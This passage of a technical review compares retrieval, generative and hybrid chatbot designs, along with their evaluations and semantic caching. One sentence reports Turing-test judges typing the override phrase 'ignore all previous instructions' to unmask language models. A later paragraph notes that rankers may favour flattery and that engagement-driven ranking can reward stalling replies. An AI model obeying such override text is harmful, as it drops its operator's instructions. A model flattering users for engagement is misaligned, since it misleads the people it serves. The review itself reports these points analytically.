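| Meena, base version | Generates | | | 72% |
| Cleverbot | Retrieves | 68% | 45% | 56% |
| Mitsuku | Follows hand-written rules | 72% | 40% | 56% |
| DialoGPT | Generates | 57% | 39% | 48% |
| XiaoIce | Mixed, with a reply bank | 45% | 17% | 31% |

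Cleverbot makes the kind of mistakes that come from choosing replies from a bank. Asked for its favorite island, it answered "Daniel I like frites," while Meena said it would have to choose Hawaii.

The table doesn't show that generation beats retrieval, because DialoGPT, which generates its replies, scored eight points below Cleverbot. But when the team gave the bots fixed openings of one to three turns instead of free conversation, DialoGPT scored higher, with 51 percent to Cleverbot's 44. The researchers suspected that Cleverbot did better in free conversation because it could steer toward subjects it handled well, and because greetings and goodbyes, which it answered reliably, take up a good part of 14 turns.

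The comparison also included no modern ranker such as a poly-encoder, and Cleverbot matched strings of characters. XiaoIce's score is the least reliable in the table, because most volunteers shared one account, which mixes different people into the profile it builds of each user, and the public version ran on a reduced index. Its makers had also designed it for long-term engagement, which SSA doesn't measure. Finally, people knew which bot they were talking to, and Roller and colleagues noticed that some had opened with "Hi Meena!"

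The more important result for the future of the two designs came from Meena's development. The team trained many versions and found that perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text, accounted for 93 percent of the variation in SSA between them. A builder could thus make a generator better at conversation by making it better at prediction, with more data and a larger network.

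Some of the gain came from how the program used the network. Meena wrote 20 replies each time and sent the most probable, which raised its score by about ten points over writing only one. The base version partly repeated itself toward the end of about a third of its chats, and it told one user some form of "I'd love to go to Japan" five times. A rule that discarded replies too similar to earlier ones raised the score from 74 to 79 percent.

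### The same two models, two opposite results

Later in 2020 Roller and colleagues at Facebook compared three systems. One was a poly-encoder with 256 million parameters that chose from the replies in its training data, and another was a generative model with 90 million parameters. The third was a retrieve-and-refine hybrid, in which the generative model is given the poly-encoder's choice before it writes its own reply. All three had trained on the same four collections of conversations. Judges answered the ACUTE-Eval question of which speaker they would prefer to talk to for a long conversation.

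The team ran the comparison twice. In each cell, the first number is the share of judges who preferred the system named first.

| Comparison | Self-chat, no minimum length | Chats with people, generated replies of at least 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval against generation | 67–33 | 29–71 |
| Retrieval against the hybrid | 60–40 | 30–70 |
| Hybrid against generation | 60–40 | 56–44 |

The poly-encoder first beat a generator two to one, then lost to the same generator by more than two to one, with both models unchanged. The two comparisons used different methods of producing the generator's replies and different settings for the conversations.

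Roller's team built replies from the generator's probabilities using beam search, which keeps the ten most probable unfinished replies, extends each with every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and again keeps the ten most probable. This tends to favor short, safe replies, because every added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of one half, a reply of five tokens has a probability of 1 in 32, and a reply of 20 tokens about 1 in a million. To counter this, the team didn't let the model end its reply before the twentieth token.

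Without a minimum reply length, a larger generator with 2.7 billion parameters averaged 9.5 tokens per reply, while people talking to people averaged 18. With a minimum of 20 tokens, it averaged 21.3, and judges of the self-chats preferred this version 83 to 17. A minimum of 40 did no better. People who chatted with the version that gave longer replies also wrote longer messages, averaging 16.3 tokens instead of 11.3, which the researchers took as a sign of interest.

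The setting may have mattered too. In the self-chats, each model had a character, sometimes a topic, and some opening lines to continue, while the people started from "Hi!" Self-chat can be unfair to a generator because it has to answer its own weak replies, whereas a retrieval system answers only sentences from its own bank. In the study by Li and colleagues, the Hugging Face generator lost to the poly-encoder 43 to 57 after talking to people and 18 to 82 after talking to itself, when its conversations quickly deteriorated.

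Roller's team never compared the poly-encoder with the unconstrained generator in chats with people, so it is unclear exactly how much each of the two causes contributed to the swing. The length rule was probably the larger one. In chats with people, the 2.7-billion-parameter model tied Meena 50–50 without the rule and won 75 to 25 with it. In comparisons with conversations between two people, the rule raised the model's share of preferences from 21 to 49 percent. When the team removed the rule from both the hybrid and the 90-million-parameter generator and collected new chats with people, the hybrid was clearly better again, so retrieved human sentences had helped most when the generator's replies were short.

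The team didn't give the poly-encoder a similar length rule. A builder could delete short replies from the bank, as Ji and colleagues did with the Weibo comments, or raise the scores of longer ones. Judges who like longer replies might have liked those too. So the experiment shows that a small generator with a length rule beats a retrieval system without one, but it doesn't quite show that generation is better.

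The near-draw with people also deserves some suspicion. In 2019 the poly-encoder scored 47 to 53 against people, almost the same as the 2.7-billion-parameter generator's 49 to 51, yet a far smaller generator easily beat a poly-encoder. The human conversations used in 2019 were between crowd workers acting out characters, while those used in 2020 came from Google's test of Meena, so the two scores against people are a poor basis for comparing the models.

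Roller and colleagues said they were nowhere near solving open-domain conversation, despite their percentages in human tests. Their best model used the phrase "lot of fun" 39 times in 100 conversations, while people never used it in the same number of lines. The model said "Do you have" 110 times, and people said it six times. A judge who reads one 14-turn conversation can't notice this repetition, but a user who came back every evening would.

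### Evidence from the age of large language models

A search of research papers from 2025 and 2026 found no test in which the same judges evaluated both a retrieve-and-rank chatbot and a current language model, so the remaining evidence is indirect. Researchers had probably stopped seeing retrieval as a serious rival.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games in which a judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time when its instructions told it to be an introverted young person who used slang, and 36 percent of the time without that character. They picked GPT-4o, also without a character, 21 percent of the time, and ELIZA, a program from 1966, 23 percent of the time.

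ELIZA was the only program in the test that relied on prewritten phrases, so it is the closest thing to a retrieval chatbot there. It is a poor stand-in, since it has no bank of conversations and no learned ranker. Cleverbot's 59 percent in 2011 is also a poor basis for comparison, because people in that contest judged one partner at a time and could call every partner human.

Even so, the test shows what fools people. The most common approach, in 61 percent of games, was small talk, which retrieval chatbots were built for. Judges explained their choices mostly by style and conversational flow, and seldom by knowledge or reasoning. GPT-4.5 doubled its score by changing its manner. In an earlier experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), ELIZA scored 22 percent, slightly higher than GPT-3.5's best result. A retrieval chatbot has a human manner because people wrote its lines, and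 in 2023 that might still have been an advantage. By 2025 a paragraph of instructions could give a generative model a human manner too.

A chatbot can pass as human for five minutes without being good company, and few studies have examined small talk itself. In *More than Chit-Chat* (2024), volunteers made small talk with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2, and raters judged the replies on brevity, tone, specificity and coherence. All three models are now old, but the choice of brevity as a criterion is interesting because four years earlier the problem with generative models was that they said too little.

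In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) asked 38 people to judge replies in simulations for professional training. The model's replies got worse as the conversation went on, especially in how natural they were and how well they kept to the context, while the human-written replies improved. People preferred the human-written dialogue overall. This doesn't show that retrieval would do better than generation, because the human replies belonged to the conversations in which they appeared, while a retrieval system would have to use replies from elsewhere.

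Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue*, found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 repeated the same conversational moves more often than people did. They labeled each reply in emotional-support chats by what it does, such as giving advice, asking a question or confirming that a feeling is reasonable. When a person used one of these moves, the chance of using it again in the next reply was 27 percent, compared with 50 to 56 percent for the models. Part of the gap is overuse, since the models gave advice in 64 to 89 percent of their replies and would often repeat it by chance. The models are also old. But users who got more of this repetition were less willing to come back, although the correlation was weak.

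### Are people's sentences more varied?

If language models all give much the same answers, a bank of sentences written by thousands of people might at least be more interesting. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) give the best-known evidence of this sameness in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests and compared the embeddings. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river.

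Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that this overstates the problem. Jiang's team had used answers to unrelated requests as a baseline, and those are bound to look different. Schaeffer's team instead used answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and these already had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Some sameness remained against this fairer baseline, as the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and Schaeffer's team also pointed out that Jiang's team had never measured how varied people's answers are.

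In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models, and the models' answers resembled each other much more than the people's did. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), a study of written debates, 45 percent of GPT's main arguments were unique even when the prompt asked for several different ones, compared with 65.3 percent of people's. Five models together recovered 98.1 percent of the arguments made by several people, but only 67.8 percent of those made by only one person.

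*One Model Is Not a Crowd* (Tripto, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of a reply bank. It compares comments people left under nearly 7,500 YouTube videos with comments that 35 language models from nine providers wrote on the same videos. When the team combined several models and assigned each a different angle, such as humor or a technical comparison, the models came closer to the human range but still didn't match it.

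So a bank of human sentences very likely holds more variety than a language model produces. None of these studies tested whether a chatbot's users would see that variety. Rankers lean toward safe replies, and if the bot always sends the top-scoring one, two people who type the same opening message get the same answer, which is less varied than anything Jiang's team measured. The one-off remarks that language models miss are also the least likely to fit a new conversation.

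The advantage may also shrink with newer banks, since they may contain more text written by AI. Tripto's team used comments from 2018 and 2019 partly to avoid such text. Schaeffer's team paid people to answer three of the open-ended requests but dropped the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

### Criterion by criterion

For chitchat, the table compares a current large language model with a retrieve-and-rank chatbot that sends its replies unchanged. Some entries are inferences from how the two designs work, because nobody has measured them side by side on those points.

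| Criterion | Retrieve-and-rank chatbot | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Human sentences, typos included | Good enough to pass for a person |
| Specificity | Limited to the nearest stored reply | Can use any detail the user gave |
| Consistency | Many authors, many biographies | One character, with lapses in long chats |
| Invented facts | Repeats old claims, true or false | Can make up new ones |
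| Variety | Wide bank, narrow choice | New wording, familiar ideas |
| Cost and latency | One pass of a small model and a search | One pass of a large model per token |
| Control | An operator can read and delete replies | No list of replies to check |

Kann, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Open-domain Dialogue Generation*, still counted fluency as an advantage of retrieval, but the practical difference has since disappeared. Language models give more specific replies because they write new text instead of choosing from existing replies. For example, a language model that reads about Professor Wang's course can write "Professor Wang".

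Consistency is harder to score. Roller and colleagues found that their generative models contradicted themselves, though larger models did so less often, and asked users about pets the users had already mentioned. When told that the user had a dog, the model tended to reply that it had one too and loved walking it, a fault that a count of contradictions would miss. A retrieval chatbot can do the same if its bank contains enough replies from dog owners. But an operator can give a language model a description of its character to follow on every turn, while a retrieval chatbot can only filter the replies in its bank.

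Retrieval has only a limited advantage over generation in avoiding invented facts in chitchat, because both kinds of bot talk about a life they don't have. In one test Meena said it had been to Fiji once, and a retrieval chatbot would similarly repeat someone else's account of a holiday as its own. The difference appears when the conversation turns to the outside world, where a generative model can state things that no one ever wrote. Roller's team found it easy to lead their model into factual errors, but ordinary users seldom ran into them because their chats started with "Hi!" and stayed shallow. A version that consulted Wikipedia before replying won 61 percent of comparisons with Meena, down from 75 percent without Wikipedia. The researchers thought it sometimes brought in facts when no one needed them.

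Retrieval still takes less computation than generation. A generator runs 20 times to produce a reply of 20 tokens, and with a beam of ten it extends ten versions on each run. A poly-encoder's transformer runs once per message, whatever the length of the reply. Today's chatbots usually write only one version and display it as they go, so the user of a text chat hardly waits. The delay is more noticeable in speech, so Ohnaka and colleagues covered it with short stored replies. For a hobbyist, or for a device without a connection, retrieval may be the only design that runs.

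The strongest remaining argument for a bank of stored replies is control. Kann and colleagues call retrieval systems relatively safe because a builder can filter out many kinds of harmful replies in advance. But the safety comes from the filtering, not from human authorship, as Iruda's operators learned. Roller's team ran a classifier for unsafe language over replies to Reddit posts. It flagged 18.5 percent of the human replies and 9.5 percent of the replies from a generator trained further on cleaner conversations. On ConvAI2 the figures were 3.8 and 1.6 percent. An unfiltered bank of those human replies would have been about twice as likely as the generator to produce a reply the classifier flagged.

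Generators tend to copy from the conversation, so a user who types abuse can sometimes get it back, even from a model trained on clean data. A retrieval chatbot can only repeat an insult that is still in its bank after filtering. It also has no instructions for a user to override. Some of the judges in Jones and Bergen's test typed "ignore all previous instructions" to unmask language models, but a retrieval chatbot would respond to that with whichever stored reply scored best.

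## Systems that combine retrieval, generation and ranking

A retrieval chatbot fails when its bank of stored replies contains nothing suitable, while the early generative models failed mostly by writing something dull. The two often failed on different messages, so researchers began combining them in one system in 2016.

### Pooling the candidates

The simplest combination sends retrieved and generated replies to the same ranker. Song, Yan and colleagues (2016), in *Two are Better than One*, built what they believed was the first such system for open conversation. It searched seven million Chinese message–reply pairs for up to 1,000 that shared the most words with the user's message, and a classifier picked the best reply. A recurrent network then took the user's message and this reply as input and wrote a second reply, which could borrow words from the first. The retrieval system's scorer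 chose between the two.

When a user praised a phone's camera, the search found the reply "I really have a crush on it." A generator without access to that reply wrote "Haha". The generator that was given the reply turned it into a Chinese saying, roughly "don't just long for it, go and get it", and the scorer chose that version.

Three volunteers rated the replies to 79 messages as bad (0), borderline (1) or good (2).

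| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.91 |
| Generator that also receives the retrieved reply | 0.97 |
| Retrieval alone | 1.00 |
| Scorer chooses between retrieval and the plain generator | 1.03 |
| Scorer chooses between retrieval and the generator that receives the retrieved reply | 1.13 |

The test used so few messages, and the raters disagreed so often, that gaps of a few hundredths mean little, and even the full system's lead over retrieval is modest evidence that it is better. The scorer picked the generated reply 55 percent of the time, so both sources contributed. But pooling can't help when every candidate is poor. When someone asked which health products to recommend for a pregnant woman, the search returned "Do you want maternity clothes?", the generator produced "Do you want some skin care products?", and the scorer chose the second.

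Microsoft's XiaoIce, which had attracted 660 million users since 2014, pooled candidates on a much larger scale. According to Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018), in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, the program first rewrites the user's message so that it makes sense without the earlier turns. If the conversation is about a singer called Ashin, "I don't like him, neither dislike him" becomes "I don't like Ashin, neither dislike Ashin". The program then collects candidates from three sources:

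- A bank of message–reply pairs supplies up to 400 candidates, through word matching and embedding search.
- A neural generator writes up to 20. At every word, it also receives a description of the user and of XiaoIce's character, an 18-year-old girl.
- A bank of single sentences from public lectures and news reports supplies up to 400 more. A search of this bank for "Beijing" alone could return sentences that merely repeat what the user said, so the program adds topics that people often mention alongside it, such as the Great Wall at Badaling.

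The ranker is a set of boosted trees, which are small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them. Its features measure how well a candidate fits the latest message, the whole session and XiaoIce's character. For candidates from the first bank, the ranker also compares the stored message with the user's. The team trained it on 50,000 conversations with replies labeled from 0 to 2. For "I did not pass the exam", the reply "It depends on whom you compare against" got a 0, "Don't worry, try it next time" got a 1, and "At least you don't have to wonder if you can pass" got a 2.

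XiaoIce picks its reply at random from the candidates that score above a threshold, so it does not always send the top one. If it has no valid candidate, it sends a prewritten line such as "Hmmm, difficult to say. What do you think?"

Three judges used the same scale to rate replies in about 4,000 conversations. All three systems in the table used the same ranker.

| Source of candidates | Average | Rated 0 | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
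|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of pairs | 0.87 | 35.0% | 42.9% | 22.1% |
| Generator | 0.40 | 66.6% | 27.3% | 6.1% |
| Both | 1.09 | 23.1% | 44.6% | 32.3% |

The generator alone failed two times out of three, yet adding it removed a third of the retrieval system's failures. If the two sources failed independently and the ranker found an acceptable reply whenever either source had one, the combined system would fail in 0.350 × 0.666 = 23.3 percent of cases, almost exactly the measured 23.1 percent. The match is partly luck, since some messages are hard for any system, but a weak source can clearly be useful if the ranker recognizes its occasional good replies. In a two-week live test, adding the generator and the bank of single sentences lengthened the average conversation by half a turn.

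XiaoIce also stored its own chats. By May 2018 it had collected more than 30 billion pairs this way, and 70 percent of its replies came from its own past conversations. Retrieved replies were therefore no longer certain to be human-written, since the generator could have produced them in an earlier chat.

### Choosing among 22 models

A team at the University of Montreal went further with MILABOT, its 2017 entry for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for voice chatbots. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes its 22 reply models, which included ELIZA-style templates, the rules of A.L.I.C.E., a question-answering service, and neural networks that retrieved or generated replies. A few replies took priority, such as the one to "What is your name?" Otherwise a learned rule chose among the candidates, most of which could be useless. When a user named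 Star Wars as a favorite movie, candidates from different models included a question about what the user had liked about the robots, the dialing code for Antarctica, and "Now whisper it to me, one more time bby."

The team's later paper, *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (2018), explains why the most pleasing reply isn't always the best choice. If a user wants to talk about politics, a joke may please for one turn and then disappoint, because the bot can't debate. A short news item may please less but lead to factual questions that the bot can answer. The team therefore trained some rules to estimate the value of a reply over the rest of the conversation:

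R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the current turn, r₂ is the reward for the next, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later turns. Suppose the joke has rewards of 4, 1 and 1, and the news item has rewards of 3, 4 and 4. With γ = 0.5, the joke's total is 4.75 and the news item's is 6, so the bot sends the news. With γ = 0.1, the joke's total is 4.11 and the news item's is 3.44, so the bot tells the joke. The team tried γ values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5.

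The team collected about 200,000 ratings of candidate replies from crowd workers and trained a network to predict them. One rule for choosing a reply was to send the candidate with the highest predicted rating. Another learned by trial and error in a simulation built from recorded chats, with the predicted ratings as rewards. A third learned directly from the scores that users had given whole conversations. The baseline used the question-answering service if it had an answer and A.L.I.C.E. otherwise. Alexa users were assigned to a rule at random and rated their conversations from 1 to 5.

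| Rule for choosing the reply | 29 July to 6 August | 6 to 15 August | 15 to 21 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 2.86 | | |
| Highest predicted rating | 2.80 | | |
| Learned in simulation | 3.15 | 2.92 | 3.06 |
| Learned from user scores | 2.86 | 3.06 | 3.03 |

The average for all teams in the semi-finals was 2.92. The headline result of 3.15 came from only about 200 ratings, with a margin of error of 0.20, and the lead disappeared in the next test. The rule trained only on crowd ratings did no better than the fixed baseline. Learning to look ahead may have helped a little, but the experiment can't show by how much.

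Running so many models was also expensive. The live system needed more than 32 graphics processors, although it gave the user only one reply per turn.

### Editing a retrieved reply

When a pooled system chooses a retrieved reply, it sends that reply unchanged, so it can still name the wrong professor. Huang and colleagues describe a method that could fix this by editing the reply. It retrieves a stored reply with its original context, compares that context with the current one, and revises the reply based on the differences. In the Weibo example, one post names Professor Li and the other Professor Wang, so comparing them shows which name to replace.

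Weston, Dinan and Miller (2018), in *Retrieve and Refine*, tried a simpler design that needs no explicit comparison. They appended the retrieved reply to the conversation, preceded by a marker, and trained an ordinary generator on the result. The generator could then copy the reply, change it or ignore it. People held 100 conversations with each version and scored how engaging it was, out of 5. They also tried to pick the character description the bot had used over a random one. Guessing would be right half the time.

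| System | Engagingness | Character recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 2.70 | 90% |
| Retriever alone | 3.66 | 73% |
| Retrieve-and-refine | 2.94 | 90% |
| The same, with a shortened context | 3.50 | 71% |
| The same, with a shortened context and exact copying | 3.80 | 65% |

The basic version was little better than the generator alone because it mostly ignored the retrieved reply. The team measured the generator's perplexity on the human replies, where lower is better. Perplexity was 31.4 without retrieval, 31.8 with the retrieved reply and 32.0 with a random sentence, so the retrieved reply was no more useful than a random one. When the team supplied the human reply itself, perplexity fell to 9.2, which shows that the generator could use a hint close to the answer.

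This happens because the generator is trained to predict the one reply that a person sent. Suppose the hiker's friend wrote "Ouch, can you still walk?" and the retriever found "Oh no, how far did you get?" The retrieved reply is good, but a generator that copies "how far" from it gets a worse training score than one that ignores it. Over thousands of such examples, the generator learns that the text after the marker rarely helps.

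The team first tried to fix this by removing the description of the bot's character from the generator's input but not the retriever's, so the generator had to rely more on the retriever. But the generator's small edits often made replies worse. In a line about trying to "peak in on a jazz concert", it replaced "peak" with "glacier". So the team added a rule to send the retrieved reply unchanged if the generated one shared more than 60 percent of its words.

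In the final version, 53 percent of replies shared more than 80 percent of their words with the retrieved one, so about half the time the system worked as a plain retrieval chatbot. Its score of 3.80 isn't clearly better than the retriever's 3.66, since scores varied widely between conversations. In a larger test of single replies, judges who had a preference chose it over the retriever 54.5 percent of the time. People recognized its characters less often because it relied on other people's sentences.

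*AARGH! End-to-end Retrieval-Generation for Task-Oriented Dialog* (2022) describes a neater remedy called α-blending, which it credits to Roller and colleagues. During training, the real reply replaces the retrieved one with probability α. Suppose a word from the retrieved reply appears in the real reply 5 percent of the time. With α = 0.3, a word after the marker appears in the real reply 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 33.5 percent of the time, so copying is now right often enough for the generator to learn it.

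The input doesn't mark which kind of reply the generator has received, so the generator has to use the context to determine whether the words fit. Raising α makes the generator copy more. If α is too high, the old problem returns because the generator also copies irrelevant details. In the tests by Roller's team, retrieve-and-refine lost its advantage once the plain generator had to write longer replies.

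### Distilling a generator into a retriever

Retrieve-and-refine runs a generator for every reply, so it loses most of the speed of retrieval. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2021), in *Distilling the Knowledge of Large-scale Generative Models into Retrieval Models*, ran the generator in advance instead. They used the largest version of BlenderBot, with 9.4 billion parameters, to write several replies to each context in four collections of conversations. They used these replies as extra correct answers for training a bi-encoder and also added them to the bank, which grew from 279,090 replies to about 3.07 million.

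The generator also graded the replies to each context:

G(c, r) = log P(r | c) / |r|

P(r | c) is the probability that the generator assigns to reply r in context c, and |r| is the reply's length in tokens. Dividing by the length keeps long replies from scoring lower just for being long. A softmax turns the grades into shares, and the bi-encoder trains partly to reproduce them. At a softmax temperature of 1, for example, three replies with grades of −1.0, −1.5 and −2.0 get shares of about 51, 31 and 19 percent. This gives credit to good alternatives, whereas ordinary training would treat one reply as right and all others as wrong. The team gave random negatives a share of zero because grading them would have taken too much computation, so a good reply among them is still treated as wrong.

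Judges then rated replies to 200 contexts for appropriateness and informativeness, each from 0 to 2. The table gives the sum of the two ratings and the time per reply on a graphics processor.

| System | Rating out of 4 | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bi-encoder | 2.60 | 26 |
| Bi-encoder with generated replies | 2.76 | 25 |
| Bi-encoder with generated replies and grades | 2.86 | 25 |
| Retrieve-and-refine with α-blending | 2.77 | 382 |
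| Generator, 90 million parameters | 2.84 | 500 |
| Generator, 9.4 billion parameters | 2.93 | 1,439 |
| Human reply | 2.79 | |

The improved bi-encoder matched the small generator in a twentieth of the time and came close to the large one in less than a fiftieth of the time. It also scored above the human replies, which is a reason to be cautious about the ratings. Its replies averaged 17.5 tokens, compared with 14.2 for human replies, and judges in earlier tests had preferred longer replies. The judges also saw one reply at a time, so they could not notice contradictions between turns.

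Most of the gain came from retraining the bi-encoder on the generated replies, which raised the rating from 2.60 to 2.74 with the old bank. Adding the replies to the bank increased its size elevenfold but raised the rating only from 2.60 to 2.62 without retraining, and from 2.74 to 2.77 with it.

The result is still a retrieval chatbot, so it can't use a detail that no stored reply contains. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the user was talking about buying books on Amazon, and the chatbot asked for the user's favorite book and said its own was a Dr. Seuss story. The reply fits well, but the chatbot has no favorite book, and its next reply may name a different one. Kim and colleagues also recommended removing false, private and offensive replies from the bank before deployment. That is much harder with three million replies than with the 10,000 that Swanson and colleagues thought people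 could check.

### Generating several replies and ranking them

A builder can also drop the bank of stored replies and keep the ranker. The generator writes several replies to the current context, and the ranker chooses one, as it does with retrieved replies. The system needs no retriever, and it has no coverage gaps because every candidate can use the user's own details.

Google's Meena worked this way in 2020, except that it had no separate ranker and sent whichever of its 20 generated replies the generator considered most probable. This method takes little extra computation, but it favors predictable replies. A separately trained ranker can score other qualities, such as whether people would enjoy the reply. DialogRPT, an early example, combined scores for human-likeness and popularity.

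Chat products later adopted reward models, which are rankers trained on human feedback. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) describes how to build a chatbot meant to entertain. The builder first fine-tunes a language model on suitable text, such as entertaining literature, and then trains a reward model on user feedback, using engagement as a proxy for reply quality. For the second step, the paper cites Irvine and colleagues (2023), who used a reward model to reject low-scoring samples before users saw them. This lengthened conversations by up to 70 percent in tests on the chat platform Chai.

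If the quality of sampled replies follows a bell curve, a perfect ranker's choice from four samples is on average 1.03 standard deviations better than a single sample, and its choice from 16 is 1.77 better. An imperfect ranker achieves only a fraction of this gain, equal to the correlation between its scores and true quality. The best ranker that Gupta and colleagues tested had a correlation of 0.38 with people's ratings, so it would gain 0.39 standard deviations with four samples and 0.67 with 16. Going from four samples to 16 quadruples the computation but adds only 0.28, whereas doubling the ranker's correlation would double the gain for any number of samples.

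The calculation assumes that the ranker's errors are random, but they may not be. If a ranker consistently overrates flattery, drawing more samples gives it more flattery to choose from. Ranking for engagement is particularly risky. Zhou's team noted that replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?" can lengthen a conversation because the user has to answer, but few people want to talk again to a bot that keeps doing this. The team therefore tracked XiaoIce's users for one to six months.

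Sampling several replies also causes a delay. A single reply can appear on the screen word by word, but a ranker can't compare replies until they are complete. Developers can avoid this delay by using the reward model to train the generator until its first attempt tends to score well. The ranker then doesn't need to run during the chat.

### Past replies as examples in a prompt

Large language models have made the editing approach much easier, because they can follow examples in a prompt without special training. The program finds the few stored past exchanges closest to the current message, puts them into the prompt, and instructs the model to reply in the same manner. For the hiker, the prompt might contain the exchange "Did a hike on Sunday, never again" and "Oh no, how far did you get?" The model could copy that reply's length and tone and write "Ouch, did they go on the way up or the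 way down?"

This makes a small bank of examples useful, because each one only has to show the style of a good answer, not fit the new message exactly. A company could use its best agents' replies, and a hobbyist could use a fictional character's lines. But the model may still copy details from an example, such as a name or a 40-dollar refund, into a reply to the wrong person, so the builder has to clean the examples almost as carefully as replies that are sent unchanged.

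### Semantic caches

Some current services send stored replies unchanged. A semantic cache stores a language model's past answers with the questions that prompted them. When a new question arrives, the program embeds it and finds the most similar stored question. If the similarity is above a threshold, the service sends the stored answer instead of running the model. This is retrieval by stored message, as in the toy bank, except that a language model wrote the replies and there is usually no ranker.

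Similar questions can need different answers, so a cache can return the wrong one. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, give the example of "How do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription". They measured how often caches make such mistakes on 150,000 web searches and 60,000 chat prompts, many of them paraphrases written by a language model. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

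| Requests | Similarity threshold | Answered from the cache | Wrong answers, share of all requests | Wrong answers, share of cached answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chat prompts | 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 7% |
| Chat prompts | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Web searches | 0.97 | 28.1% | 4.7% | 17% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

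These rates are probably too high. When people checked a sample without seeing the labels, they found that the labels were unreliable for very similar questions. This may be why the error rate among cached chat answers stops falling at the strictest threshold.

Xin and Abouelseoud then added a cross-encoder to check doubtful matches before the user saw them, which turns the cache back into a retrieve-and-rank system. A perfect checker would have let the cache answer 21 to 28 percentage points more requests with the same number of errors. A standard cross-encoder gained one to three points on the chat prompts and did worse than a simple threshold on the searches. Once trained on examples from the same kind of traffic, it beat the threshold in every comparison on three datasets, by up to seven points. The check took about 33 milliseconds but ran only on doubtful matches, so it added 9 to 19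 milliseconds to the average request.

Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, considered operators who might allow wrong answers on at most 0.5, 1 or 2 percent of requests. Fixed thresholds exceeded these limits by up to ten times. The team's own method always stayed within them, but at the 1 percent limit it answered only 25.5 percent of chat prompts and 6.9 percent of searches from the cache. Thirty percent of the searches had no paraphrase in the data, so no cache could have answered them.

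Caches work best when requests follow a template. The method in *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) stores a small program that builds the answer from the parts of the request that change, such as the name of an item. On synthetic requests where only those parts varied, it answered more than 97 percent from the cache, and about 2 percent of those answers were wrong. When the verbs varied too, the share answered from the cache fell to 84 percent and errors became more common.

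### Why chitchat suits caches badly

Chitchat has almost none of that regularity. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, tested caches on the first messages of real chatbot conversations. The caches found a match for 51 to 57 percent of messages, but a language model judged that only 3 to 4 percent of a sample of these matches could share an answer, suggesting that about 2 percent of all messages could reuse one.

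The test was harsh in some ways, because the team used a very loose threshold and removed exact repeats, such as a second "hello", which are the easiest messages to answer from a cache. The judge was also a small model, and no person checked its labels. But a stricter threshold would not have solved the problem. Even in the closest tenth of the matches, only 9 percent could share an answer. The rest often failed because two people had used the same long template with different contents.

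First messages are also easier to match than later ones, because they have no earlier turns. Later in a conversation, "yes, a bit" may answer a question about sore knees or one about jazz, but its embedding is the same in both cases. Xin and Abouelseoud cite a 2026 study by Atalar and colleagues of caching in conversations with several turns. Given one reusable match and one unusable match, embedding similarity ranked the reusable one higher 62 to 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model trained on judged examples did so 75 to 89 percent of the time. Adding the earlier turns to the search makes matches safer but rarer, because long conversations almost never repeat.

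Repetition also matters more in conversation. Nobody minds if a thousand people get the same correct answer about a baggage allowance, but a user who mentions a bad day twice in a week will notice if the chatbot repeats the same words of comfort. The savings are also smaller, because a language model costs more to run the longer its answer is, and a chitchat reply is often a single sentence.

XiaoIce came closest to being a successful cache for chitchat, since most of its replies came from its own past conversations. Besides matching messages by similarity, it rewrote each message to include context from earlier turns, ranked hundreds of candidates against the whole session, and chose at random among the good ones so that the same message could get different replies.
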